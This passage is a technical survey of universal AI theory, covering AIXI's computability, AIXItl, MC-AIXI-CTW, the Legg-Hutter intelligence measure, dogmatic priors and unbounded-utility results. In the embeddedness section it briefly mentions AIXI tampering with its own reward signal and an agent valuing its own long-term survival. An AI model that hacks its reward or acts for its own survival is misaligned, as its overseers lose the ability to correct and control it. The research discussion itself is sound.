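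The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but most discounts introduce an arbitrary time scale. Hutter favours multiplying the reward in cycle k by 2^(−K(k)). This brings Kolmogorov complexity into the theory a second time, and the agent looks ahead over a span that grows faster than any computable function.

### Beyond limit computability

No program computes AIXI, whichever reference machine is used. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* with a variant of Putnam's diagonal argument. If a program did compute AIXI's actions, there would be a computable environment that runs this program, gives no reward as long as the agent follows it, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation.

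If AIXI never deviated, it would never earn any reward in this environment. Because it predicts its own behaviour reliably, the reward it expects from carrying on would sink towards zero. But the environment starts with some positive weight w, which cannot have fallen because the environment has predicted every percept correctly. A deviation therefore has an expected value of at least w. Once the expected value of carrying on drops below w, AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

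M's predictions are also incomputable, but a program can approximate them in the limit. For AIXI, even approximation in the limit can fail, and Leike and Hutter identify two causes.

One is that a program cannot detect a tie. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.6. Their estimates may be 0.59 and 0.58 at one stage and 0.598 and 0.599 at the next, and which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. A program that always picks the action with the higher estimate would then never settle on one. Either action would be fine, but confirming this would require the program to establish that the two values are exactly equal.

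The other cause is Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited future. It weights the total reward over m cycles by the probability that the environment produces all m percepts, and then lets m grow without limit. Some hypotheses in the mixture stop producing output, like the program that prints a single 0 and then nothing more. Their rewards disappear in the limit, so the agent in effect assumes that it will survive forever.

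Leike and Hutter give an example in which this assumption leads to a bad choice. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition assigns no value to α, so the agent takes β. The definition is also hard to compute, because a hypothesis counts only if it will produce percepts forever. Even a device that solved the halting problem could only confirm this for one m at a time.

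Both problems have a remedy. To deal with ties, Leike and Hutter accept any action whose value is within a margin ε of the best. A program can then, for example, keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than half the margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, the program can switch only a few more times. The loss in value is small because the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

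Defining value recursively, as the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows, removes the assumption of survival. Each reward is then weighted by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to give it, and α has value 1. If no reward is negative, further calculation can only add to the total. The value is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below, so it is limit computable.

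In the table below, "one level up" means limit computable with a device that solves the halting problem, and "two levels up" means limit computable with a device one step stronger.

| Agent | Always takes a best action | Stays within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, unlimited future | At most two levels up | One level up, and not limit computable on some reference machines |
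| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | At most one level up | Limit computable |
| AIXI, recursive definition, unlimited future | At most one level up | Limit computable |
| Agent that knows its true environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

The paper uses specially built environments to prove that ties are an obstacle. It proves only weaker lower bounds for AIXI's own mixture, so an exact recursive AIXI might be easier to compute than the table indicates.

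A side effect of the new definition is that shifting every reward by the same amount matters if the environment can end, though it makes no difference in one that never ends. After the end, the agent receives zero reward, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the best if they lie between −1 and 0.

Leike and Hutter regard the near-optimal recursive agent as the limit-computable "perfect agent" they set out to find. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, they also describe a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, is guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, goes to zero. Neither agent indicates when its current choice has become a good one.

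### AIXItl: limits on length and time

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas AIXI's mixture consists of environments. In every cycle, each candidate outputs an action and a rating of how much reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating.

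Hutter admits a program only if there is a formal proof that its rating of itself never exceeds its true expected reward under ξ. Without this requirement, a program that always gave itself the highest possible rating would always be selected.

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of up to l_P bits and check which of them are proofs, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. Keep those programs.
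2. Discard the programs longer than l bits. Stop any other program after t steps in a cycle, and give it a rating of 0 for that cycle if it has not finished.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the whole history, including actions that other programs proposed.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the preparation takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l. Even if l is only 100 bits, less than the 128 bits of the Python program that prints a million zeros, a cycle lasts about 4 × 10^16 years at one microsecond per candidate. Hutter mentions a construction that removes the factor 2^l but adds an even larger fixed computation time at the start.

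The optimality theorem compares AIXItl with any program within the limits on length and time that has a proof, at most l_P bits long, that it never overrates itself. In every cycle, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that program's. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than such programs in this sense, but the theorem compares provable ratings, not the rewards received. AIXItl will choose a mediocre chess program over a superb one that always rates itself at 0, as long as the mediocre one has a higher rating. It also excludes any program for which the shortest proof that it never overrates itself is longer than l_P bits.

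The search keeps very little of the simplicity weighting, since a 10-bit candidate has no advantage over a 100-bit one. Kolmogorov complexity remains in ξ, the standard used in the proofs to check each rating. AIXItl never has to compute ξ, because it needs only proofs that the ratings lie below an expected reward that nobody can calculate.

### When the agent is part of its environment

Hutter's comparison assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its actions. But a real machine has memory chips that other things can read, heat or overwrite. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AIXItl's optimality fails for such a machine. His example was a game that an agent wins by committing itself in advance.

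In a simple game of this kind, a referee reads the agent's program and pays $100 if the program is certain to hand back $1 afterwards. A one-line program that always pays wins $99. When AIXItl has to choose whether to pay, the referee has already decided, so paying would only lose it $1. AIXItl therefore refuses, even if it knows the rules, and the referee foresees this and gives it nothing. AIXItl is supposed to do at least as well as every short program, but the theorem does not cover this game because the referee responds to the agent's program instead of its actions.

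Soares considered connecting AIXItl's output to its own program so that it could rewrite itself. But the result would no longer be AIXItl, and nothing guarantees that its successor would even have a model of the world. He also pointed out that AIXI's formula assumes the agent will keep using it to choose actions, so the agent places no value on protecting the hardware that runs the calculation, even from a stray cosmic ray.

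Some defenders answered that any agent without prior knowledge of its surroundings could wreck itself by rewriting its program, and that someone who knew the game had written the winning program. This is a fair point about an agent new to the game, but an AIXItl that has learned the rules still refuses to pay. In another proposal, AIXItl runs inside a protective layer, and each of its actions is a complete new program for the robot. The program runs until it halts, and then a backup restores AIXItl. This refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never change its own code. However, AIXItl cannot reason about the backup, which its environment can damage.

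AIXI can learn about its own body to some extent. Its hypotheses include detailed simulations of a world containing a robot with a camera and a processor, and these gain weight if they predict well. AIXI could therefore learn that covering the camera will blank its observations. But every such simulation takes the robot's next action as an input from outside, so no hypothesis lets a fault in the simulated processor change that action. A machine needs to learn that such faults can change its actions if it is to protect its processor.

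Hutter concedes part of the objection in his paper. He describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good, before it can learn from the experience. Such a robot needs built-in abilities that keep it alive, like the reflexes of animals. He adds that AIXI may tamper with its own reward signal, though he expects it to resist doing so if this threatens its long-term survival.

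In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn these arguments into theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that uses a single universal distribution over both actions and percepts. This agent also predicts its own actions, so its hypotheses can include the agent as part of the world.

A similar problem arises when AIXI meets a copy of itself. A program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, but no program can approximate AIXI this way, so none of the hypotheses describes the copy exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a limit-computable class of environments large enough to contain the agents reasoning about it. Agents learn to play near-optimal responses to one another if they repeatedly draw an environment from this class, with probability proportional to its current weight, and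 act optimally in it.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a compressor as a world model

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both halves of the formula with methods that need less computation. It uses context tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs, and a random search instead of the alternating maxima and sums.

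Context tree weighting is a compression method that predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies how many of those bits matter. One tree might ignore the past completely. Another might look at the last bit and, if it is a 0, also at the one before, which gives it three cases, or leaves. Each leaf counts the 0s and 1s that have followed its context and predicts a 1 with probability

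(ones seen + ½) / (bits seen + 1).

This is nearly Laplace's rule, applied separately to each context.

The prior over trees takes the place of 2^(−K(ν)). A tree's code lists its nodes in order, with 1 for a node that branches and 0 for a leaf. A leaf at the maximum depth D needs no symbol. With D = 3, the three-leaf tree with the five-bit code 10100 has weight 2^(−5). The weights of all trees are computable and add up to exactly 1.

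Context improves prediction on the sequence 0101..., where Laplace's rule never does better than a coin toss. With D = 1, the mixture contains two trees, each with an initial weight of ½. One uses no context, and the other uses only the last bit. After eleven bits, the first serving only as context, the second tree has 99.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of about 91%.

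The number of trees grows from 26 at a depth of 3 to about 210 billion at a depth of 6, but context tree weighting still computes the exact average over all of them. It keeps one full tree of counts and works upwards from the bottom. At each node it averages two probabilities for the data seen there: the probability if the node is a leaf, and the product of the probabilities from its two branches. A new bit affects only the nodes on one path, so an update takes about D steps.

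Veness and colleagues turn this into a world model by writing actions, observations and rewards as bits. The action bits serve as context, and the model predicts only the percept bits, which encode observations and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) used one tree for all the percept bits. The version with a separate tree for each percept bit did no worse and sometimes slightly better.

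The model keeps a guarantee similar to AIXI's. If a tree with fixed probabilities generates the data, the mixture's encoding is longer than that of someone who knows the tree by at most the length of the tree's code plus about ½ log₂ n + 1 bits for each leaf, where n is the number of bits observed at that leaf. For the tree with three leaves and a million bits at each, the bound is about 38 bits. This guarantee replaces K(μ) with a code length that can be read directly from the tree, plus a term that grows slowly with the data.

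### Planning by sampling

Even with this model, calculating the maxima and sums exactly is infeasible. The largest test, a version of Pacman, has 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, so looking four cycles ahead would mean considering about 5 × 10^21 futures, without counting the different rewards. The agent instead samples futures, usually 500 per decision, and builds a search tree as it goes.

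1. Starting from the present, it follows the tree built so far. It prefers actions with a high average reward, but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The world model supplies a random percept after each action.
2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it takes random actions until it has looked m cycles ahead.
4. It adds the total reward to the averages of all the situations it passed through.

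During a sampled future, the agent updates its model on the imagined percepts as if they were real, then undoes the updates afterwards. This lets it recognise that trying something out can be worthwhile, as in the example with two levers. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the exact values under the model.

In practice the agent looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, too short a span for most exploration to show a benefit. Veness and colleagues therefore added a rule of thumb that made it take random actions during training, whereas AIXI's exploration follows from its formula. In Pacman the agent began with random actions 99.99% of the time, and that share halved about every 70,000 cycles.

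### Tests and limits

The tests date from around 2010 and ran on an eight-core workstation. Most were small puzzles from the research literature whose rules the agent had to discover. In Tiger, for example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger, which is 85% reliable and gives a reward of −1, or open a door and find either the gold (+10) or the tiger (−100). In the extended version, the agent can listen only while seated, must stand up before opening a door, and gets 30 for the gold. The last column of the table shows the result of a simpler search that tries each first action and then continues at random.

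| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle | With the simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
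| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent equalled or beat two rivals on every puzzle. One of them, Active-LZ, uses a Lempel–Ziv compressor as its world model and learned much more slowly. The last column suggests that most of the tasks tested the world model, since the simpler search did almost as well on all but two.

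Pacman was harder. The agent could see only the walls next to it and any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, and could sense whether food was nearby. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The main limitation is the class of models. In Pacman, one cycle takes 26 bits, and the trees used about the last 96 bits, so the agent's predictions drew on fewer than four cycles of its past. An environment that shows a password once and asks for it a thousand cycles later is very simple to describe, so AIXI's mixture gives it a high weight. No tree of this depth can represent that environment or one that outputs the digits of π. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, which would need huge trees and a prohibitive amount of experience.

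They argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows, for environments inside the class. This requires the next percept to depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, and every mistake to be recoverable. They admit that the argument is not completely rigorous.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the deep Q-network of 2013 to 2015, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and reached 75% of a human tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It used a neural network to estimate the value of each action and had no mixture over environments.

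### Newer variants

Recent theoretical work has tried to remove the computationally intensive planning step from AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments. It gives more weight to the policies that correctly predict its own actions, and uses them to predict its later behaviour. It can then value each action by assuming it will behave as usual afterwards, improve slightly on that behaviour, and repeat, without searching through every sequence of actions.

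*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts the total reward over the next H cycles directly from the history and a proposed action. To make this an ordinary prediction problem, it scales the total to between 0 and 1 and rounds it down to one of a fixed number of steps. With ten steps, a total of 0.37 becomes 0.3, and the rounding error is always below 0.1.

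Both agents shorten the calculation that follows prediction, but the universal mixtures they use for prediction are as incomputable as AIXI's. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computation for each equal gain in intelligence, and describes them as of more theoretical than practical interest.

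## Scoring an agent's intelligence across all computable environments

AIXI maximises its expected reward under a mixture of environments that favours the simple ones. The same mixture can be used to grade any other agent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

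Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), with the sum over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The sum covers only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the formula needs no discount for later rewards.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want the score to reward agents that use Occam's razor. Suppose a player is offered twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and wins each note by saying "yes". After twelve notes, a sensible player expects "yes" to win the thirteenth. In another version of the game, a player who says "yes" to the thirteenth note is shot, and a dim player who has noticed no pattern may survive by luck. That version takes more bits to describe than the game without the special rule, so it has less weight, and the sensible player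 does better than the dim one on average.

AIXI has the highest possible score under this formula, while the chess computer Deep Blue has a very low one. If chess takes 1,000 bits to specify, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1,000) to the total. A program that just records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank, since much of the brain specialises in processing human senses.

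### One bit can reverse a ranking

A toy version has three environments. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between two buttons to be rewarded, and in the third it has to find a longer pattern. Agent A quickly settles on whichever single button has given the best rewards. Agent B looks for patterns and takes longer to settle.

| | Left button | Alternation | Longer pattern | Score of A | Score of B |
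|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Expected reward of B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Complexity on machine 1 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.256 | 0.225 |
| Complexity on machine 2 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| Complexity on machine 3 | 5 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.103 | 0.291 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.256, which is more than B scores. Describing the first environment takes one more bit on machine 2, which is enough to give B the higher score. On machine 3, B's score is nearly three times A's. The invariance theorem allows far larger changes than these.

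Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

No program can compute Υ, because the formula contains K. Legg and Hutter defend their definition of intelligence by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence for many regularities but never for all of them. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

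Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which samples programs at random instead of calculating the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment. Random sampling favours short programs, as Solomonoff's prior M does, so the score is an unweighted average of the agent's results over the sample. Every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest.

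Sampling takes far less computation than finding each environment's complexity. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test, an earlier test from 1998, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. With sampling, however, the tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is.

The programs are in BF, a language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, change the number under it, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that some environments involve chance.

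1. Draw random symbols until the one that ends the program comes up. Delete pointless code, such as a "+" followed by a "−", and reject programs that lack an instruction to read or to write.
2. In each cycle, put the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape and run the program.
3. Use the first number it writes as the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next as the observation. End the cycle if the program tries to write more than that.
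4. Discard the program if it runs for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle.
5. After a fixed number of cycles, record the agent's reward. Then run the same program again with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

Step 4 removes programs that never halt, along with some that are merely slow. About 90% of the programs stay within the limit.

With trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest.

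| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes each reward back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Predicts with context trees and plans by sampling futures |

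Legg and Veness had expected this ranking. In shorter trials MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the other agents stayed in the same order, apparently because its world model takes longer to learn. More search per decision consistently raised its score. Longer contexts seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

### Errors that more samples cannot remove

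The error from sampling programs at random is the easiest to reduce. If scores on single trials had a standard deviation of 50 points, a sample of 10,000 independent programs would give a margin of error of about one point, and 40,000 would halve it. Legg and Veness made their test about four times as efficient by drawing more programs of the kinds on which scores varied most. They also recommend comparing two agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier set.

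With unlimited samples, the score would converge to the agent's expected reward on BF programs that stay within 1,000 steps per cycle, in trials of a fixed length. This can still be far from Υ. The step limit removes about a tenth of the programs. On a scale from −100 to 100, including them could move an average by at most 20 points, and raising the limit made no measurable difference in the experiments. Trial length matters more, as the results for MC-AIXI show. More computing power allows higher limits and longer trials, but a tester can never be certain that a still longer trial would leave the ranking unchanged.

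Sampling more BF programs makes the BF score more precise but does not remove its dependence on the choice of language. A reference machine resembling LISP would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. Legg and Veness repeated the test with 2, 10 and 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, and with reward and observation in the opposite order. The results were qualitatively the same, but all of these machines are still versions of BF. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, and are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried.

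Legg and Veness also describe a test from the same year by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that avoids random programs. It uses small environments with 3, 6 or 9 states and measures their complexity by compressing a description with gzip. Humans did no better on it than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had the kind of simple random structure that suits algorithms, and they think the test departs too far from Υ.

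### A prior that deters exploration

The reference machine distorted the score in the toy example, and it can also distort the agent if the agent's beliefs come from such a machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) show how severe this distortion can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They use a later version of the measure, which discounts future rewards, scales the total to between 0 and 1, and includes environments that a program can only approximate from below.

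In the two-lever example, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.4 and the right lever would always give 1, but the agent does not know this. Let π be the policy "always pull the left lever". Leike and Hutter construct a prior that keeps AIXI on this policy, and the same construction works for any computable π.

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays nothing, forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
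3. Combine the two as ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment in ξ still has some weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too.

With ε = 0.01, about 99% of the weight in ξ′ is on ν. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its observations can't shift weight between them. Even after a million pulls, the agent still assigns a probability of about 99% to the right lever leading to hell. Pulling the right lever therefore has an expected value of at most about 0.0099, while the left lever is worth about 0.4. The agent never pulls the right lever, so it never learns that doing so would not lead to hell. It may deviate from π only if the expected reward from following π falls to around ε.

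Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The machine behind it can be close to an ordinary one. It can run any program written for the original machine with only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter must include a description of the original machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is as simple as "always left".

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions when it has a fixed lifetime of m cycles and chooses between the actions 0 and 1. The machine reads m bits before the program proper, and flips the agent's action in cycle t if the t-th of these bits is 1. Because the bits are random, the environment receives a series of coin tosses whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits and each lifetime needs a different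 machine.

### Why they call the measure subjective

The dogmatic prior allows someone to rig an intelligence test by changing either the agent or the measure. With the measure fixed, for any ε, some version of AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score, because its prior makes it follow a terrible policy. If the agent is fixed instead, the measure can give weight 1−ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 1−ε.

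Conversely, for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Passive prediction does not have this problem, although it uses the same kind of prior. The invariance theorem implies that changing the reference machine raises the bound on a predictor's errors by at most a constant. The data do not depend on the predictions, so even a false hypothesis with a high weight continues to be tested. But AIXI's data depend on its actions, so it may never correct its beliefs about the actions it avoids.

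Leike and Hutter separate the two cases with a task in which the agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior matched to a policy that gets only every third bit right, it follows that policy and averages a reward of 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. But if the agent cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at the task, because threats about later cycles don't affect it. The damage therefore comes from planning ahead under a bad prior. Any Bayesian agent is vulnerable if its hypotheses include environments that react to its actions and the weights can be chosen freely. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, a class of environments in which no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead.

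### Replies and the search for a natural machine

Legg and Veness responded to earlier warnings about bad reference machines by arguing that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score well on any machine if it can first train on sample environments. The dogmatic prior undermines this argument, because an agent that expects deviating from π to go badly will also follow π during training, as long as π keeps yielding reward.

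Extra exploration is a better remedy. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, sometimes explores even when its beliefs imply that it shouldn't. On every reference machine, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, but it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where even the best policy earns almost nothing. And although BayesExp overcomes a bad prior, the score Υ still depends on the reference machine.

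One could instead exclude the bad machines. The construction of the dogmatic prior proves that such machines exist, but it doesn't show that BF or LISP is one of them. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and a standard one each have a short interpreter for the other, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Veness raise the possibility of a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would make the score more relevant to practical problems, but the machine would be much harder to build and would no longer be neutral between possible worlds.

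Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for a purely mathematical standard. He began by observing that rigged machines, such as one with a million coin tosses built in, can easily imitate ordinary machines but are hard for ordinary machines to imitate. This suggests a random walk among machines. After a machine reads one random bit, the way it treats the rest of its input defines a machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each universal machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

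Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a sequence of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine Mn reads n bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence is ½ at M1, ¼ at M2 and ⅛ at M3, and it shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M1 has about a 29% chance of never leaving.

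The walk does settle on some smaller families of machines, such as one in which a certain input pattern resets every machine to the same starting point, but someone has to choose the pattern and the starting point. Müller also gives a general reason why no family can be the natural one. The machines in any family on which the walk settles can be modified to print a particular string of coin tosses wherever they would have printed a million zeros, and vice versa. The walk also settles on the modified family, where the coin-toss string has the probability that the zeros had before. Müller interprets such a swap as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and expects every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine to fail for the same reason.

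His argument is convincing against any standard for choosing a machine that considers only how machines imitate one another, since renaming leaves those relations unchanged. One could still choose a machine on other grounds, such as how well its short programs match the problems people care about. The resulting score would measure success at those problems, which is useful but narrower than what Legg and Hutter set out to define.

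*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some other weighting must then replace simplicity. Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents because every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing, for any two agents whose rewards differ in some environment, a new environment that leads both to a point where they choose different actions, then gives the first agent a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the second 0. Another environment does the reverse, so which agent ranks higher depends entirely on the weights.

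## Expected utility under a simplicity prior

The environments in Legg and Hutter's score Υ give a total reward of at most 1, and AIXI's rewards also have an upper limit, but many preferences seem to have no such limit. For someone who holds that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is) is unbounded. A simplicity prior can make the expected utility of every action infinite or undefined for such an agent, because short programs can describe enormous outcomes.

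### Short programs with long outputs

Suppose an agent believes that a halting program generates its world, and its utility is the number of bits the program writes. Its expected utility is

Σ 2^(−|p|) ℓ(p), with the sum over all programs p that halt,

where ℓ(p) is the number of bits that p writes. Two Python programs show the problem. Their lengths include a newline, and each printed 0 counts as one bit.

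| Program | Length | Bits written | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print("0"*9**9)` | 128 bits | 387,420,489 | About 10^(−30) |
| `print("0"*9**9**9)` | 152 bits | A number with 369,693,100 digits | A number with 369,693,054 digits |

Each further `**9` adds 24 bits to the program, which divides its weight by about 17 million, but it also adds another level of exponentiation to the output. The contributions keep growing, so the sum is infinite.

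No computable penalty on length is steep enough to prevent this. For any computable function f, a program of about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant can contain the number n, calculate f(n) and write more than f(n) bits. When n is large, this program is shorter than n bits. The longest output of an n-bit program therefore grows faster than any computable function of n.

Prediction with the same prior works because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so the contributions shrink along with the weights. Utilities have no upper bound, so their contributions to the expected utility may not shrink in the same way.

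### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves, under three assumptions, that the problem affects every unbounded computable utility function. His agent faces something like a machine with numbered buttons, each of which returns a number. The agent has tried finitely many buttons and wants to know the expected utility of pressing a new one, k.

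- The hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- The prior has a computable floor. Given the number of any program that computes such a function, one can calculate a positive lower limit on that function's probability.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is never below some computable function that is itself unbounded.

The prior itself need not be computable. The weights 2^(−K) qualify because the n-th program has complexity at most about 2 log₂ n plus a constant, so its weight is at least on the order of 1/n².

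The proof finds hypotheses whose utility outgrows their improbability.

1. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for button k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. Turn each program that returns a number N into a hypothesis. The hypothesis repeats the known results for the buttons already tried. For a new button, it returns an outcome whose utility is at least N in size, which a search will find because the utility is unbounded.
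3. This conversion is mechanical, so one can calculate a number q(j) such that every hypothesis built from the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
4. For infinitely many j, B(j) is at least q(j). The sum for the expected utility then has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge.

If utility is bounded, the sum always converges, since the probabilities add up to at most 1. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

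More evidence does not rule out the troublesome hypotheses, because they already contain it. The unfinished note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a program that replays everything the agent has observed so far and then simulates a long, happy life m↑↑↑m times, where the arrows stand for an operation that grows far faster than exponentiation. Only m varies, and specifying it takes about log₂ m bits.

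*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the earlier result to an agent that acts repeatedly, as AIXI does. Utility can depend on the whole infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls it computably unbounded from above if a program can find, for any chosen level, a finite beginning of such a sequence that guarantees utility above that level. In that case, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expectation is always undefined.

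The environments in that proof ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same terms to every policy's expected utility. Cancelling those terms would not restore a ranking of policies, because an environment that takes a few more bits to describe can give its enormous payoff for one action only, and another can do so for the alternative.

De Blanc concedes that defining utility over perceptions is questionable, since people care about their families and not merely about perceiving them. For other utility functions, whether expected utility converges would depend on the details. He also suggests an uncomputable utility, the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which he says is unbounded but always has a finite expectation. This is true for his paper's example prior, which gives the i-th program a weight proportional to 2^(−i), but not for the prior 2^(−K). At least half of all k-bit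 strings have a complexity of k−1 or more, and each has a weight of at least about 2^(−k)/k². Up to a constant factor, the strings of length k therefore add at least 1/k to the expected utility, which is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had discussed the problem with de Blanc in 2006, turned it into a story, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of that many 3s. The number 3^^^^3 is far larger still, yet a short program can compute it.

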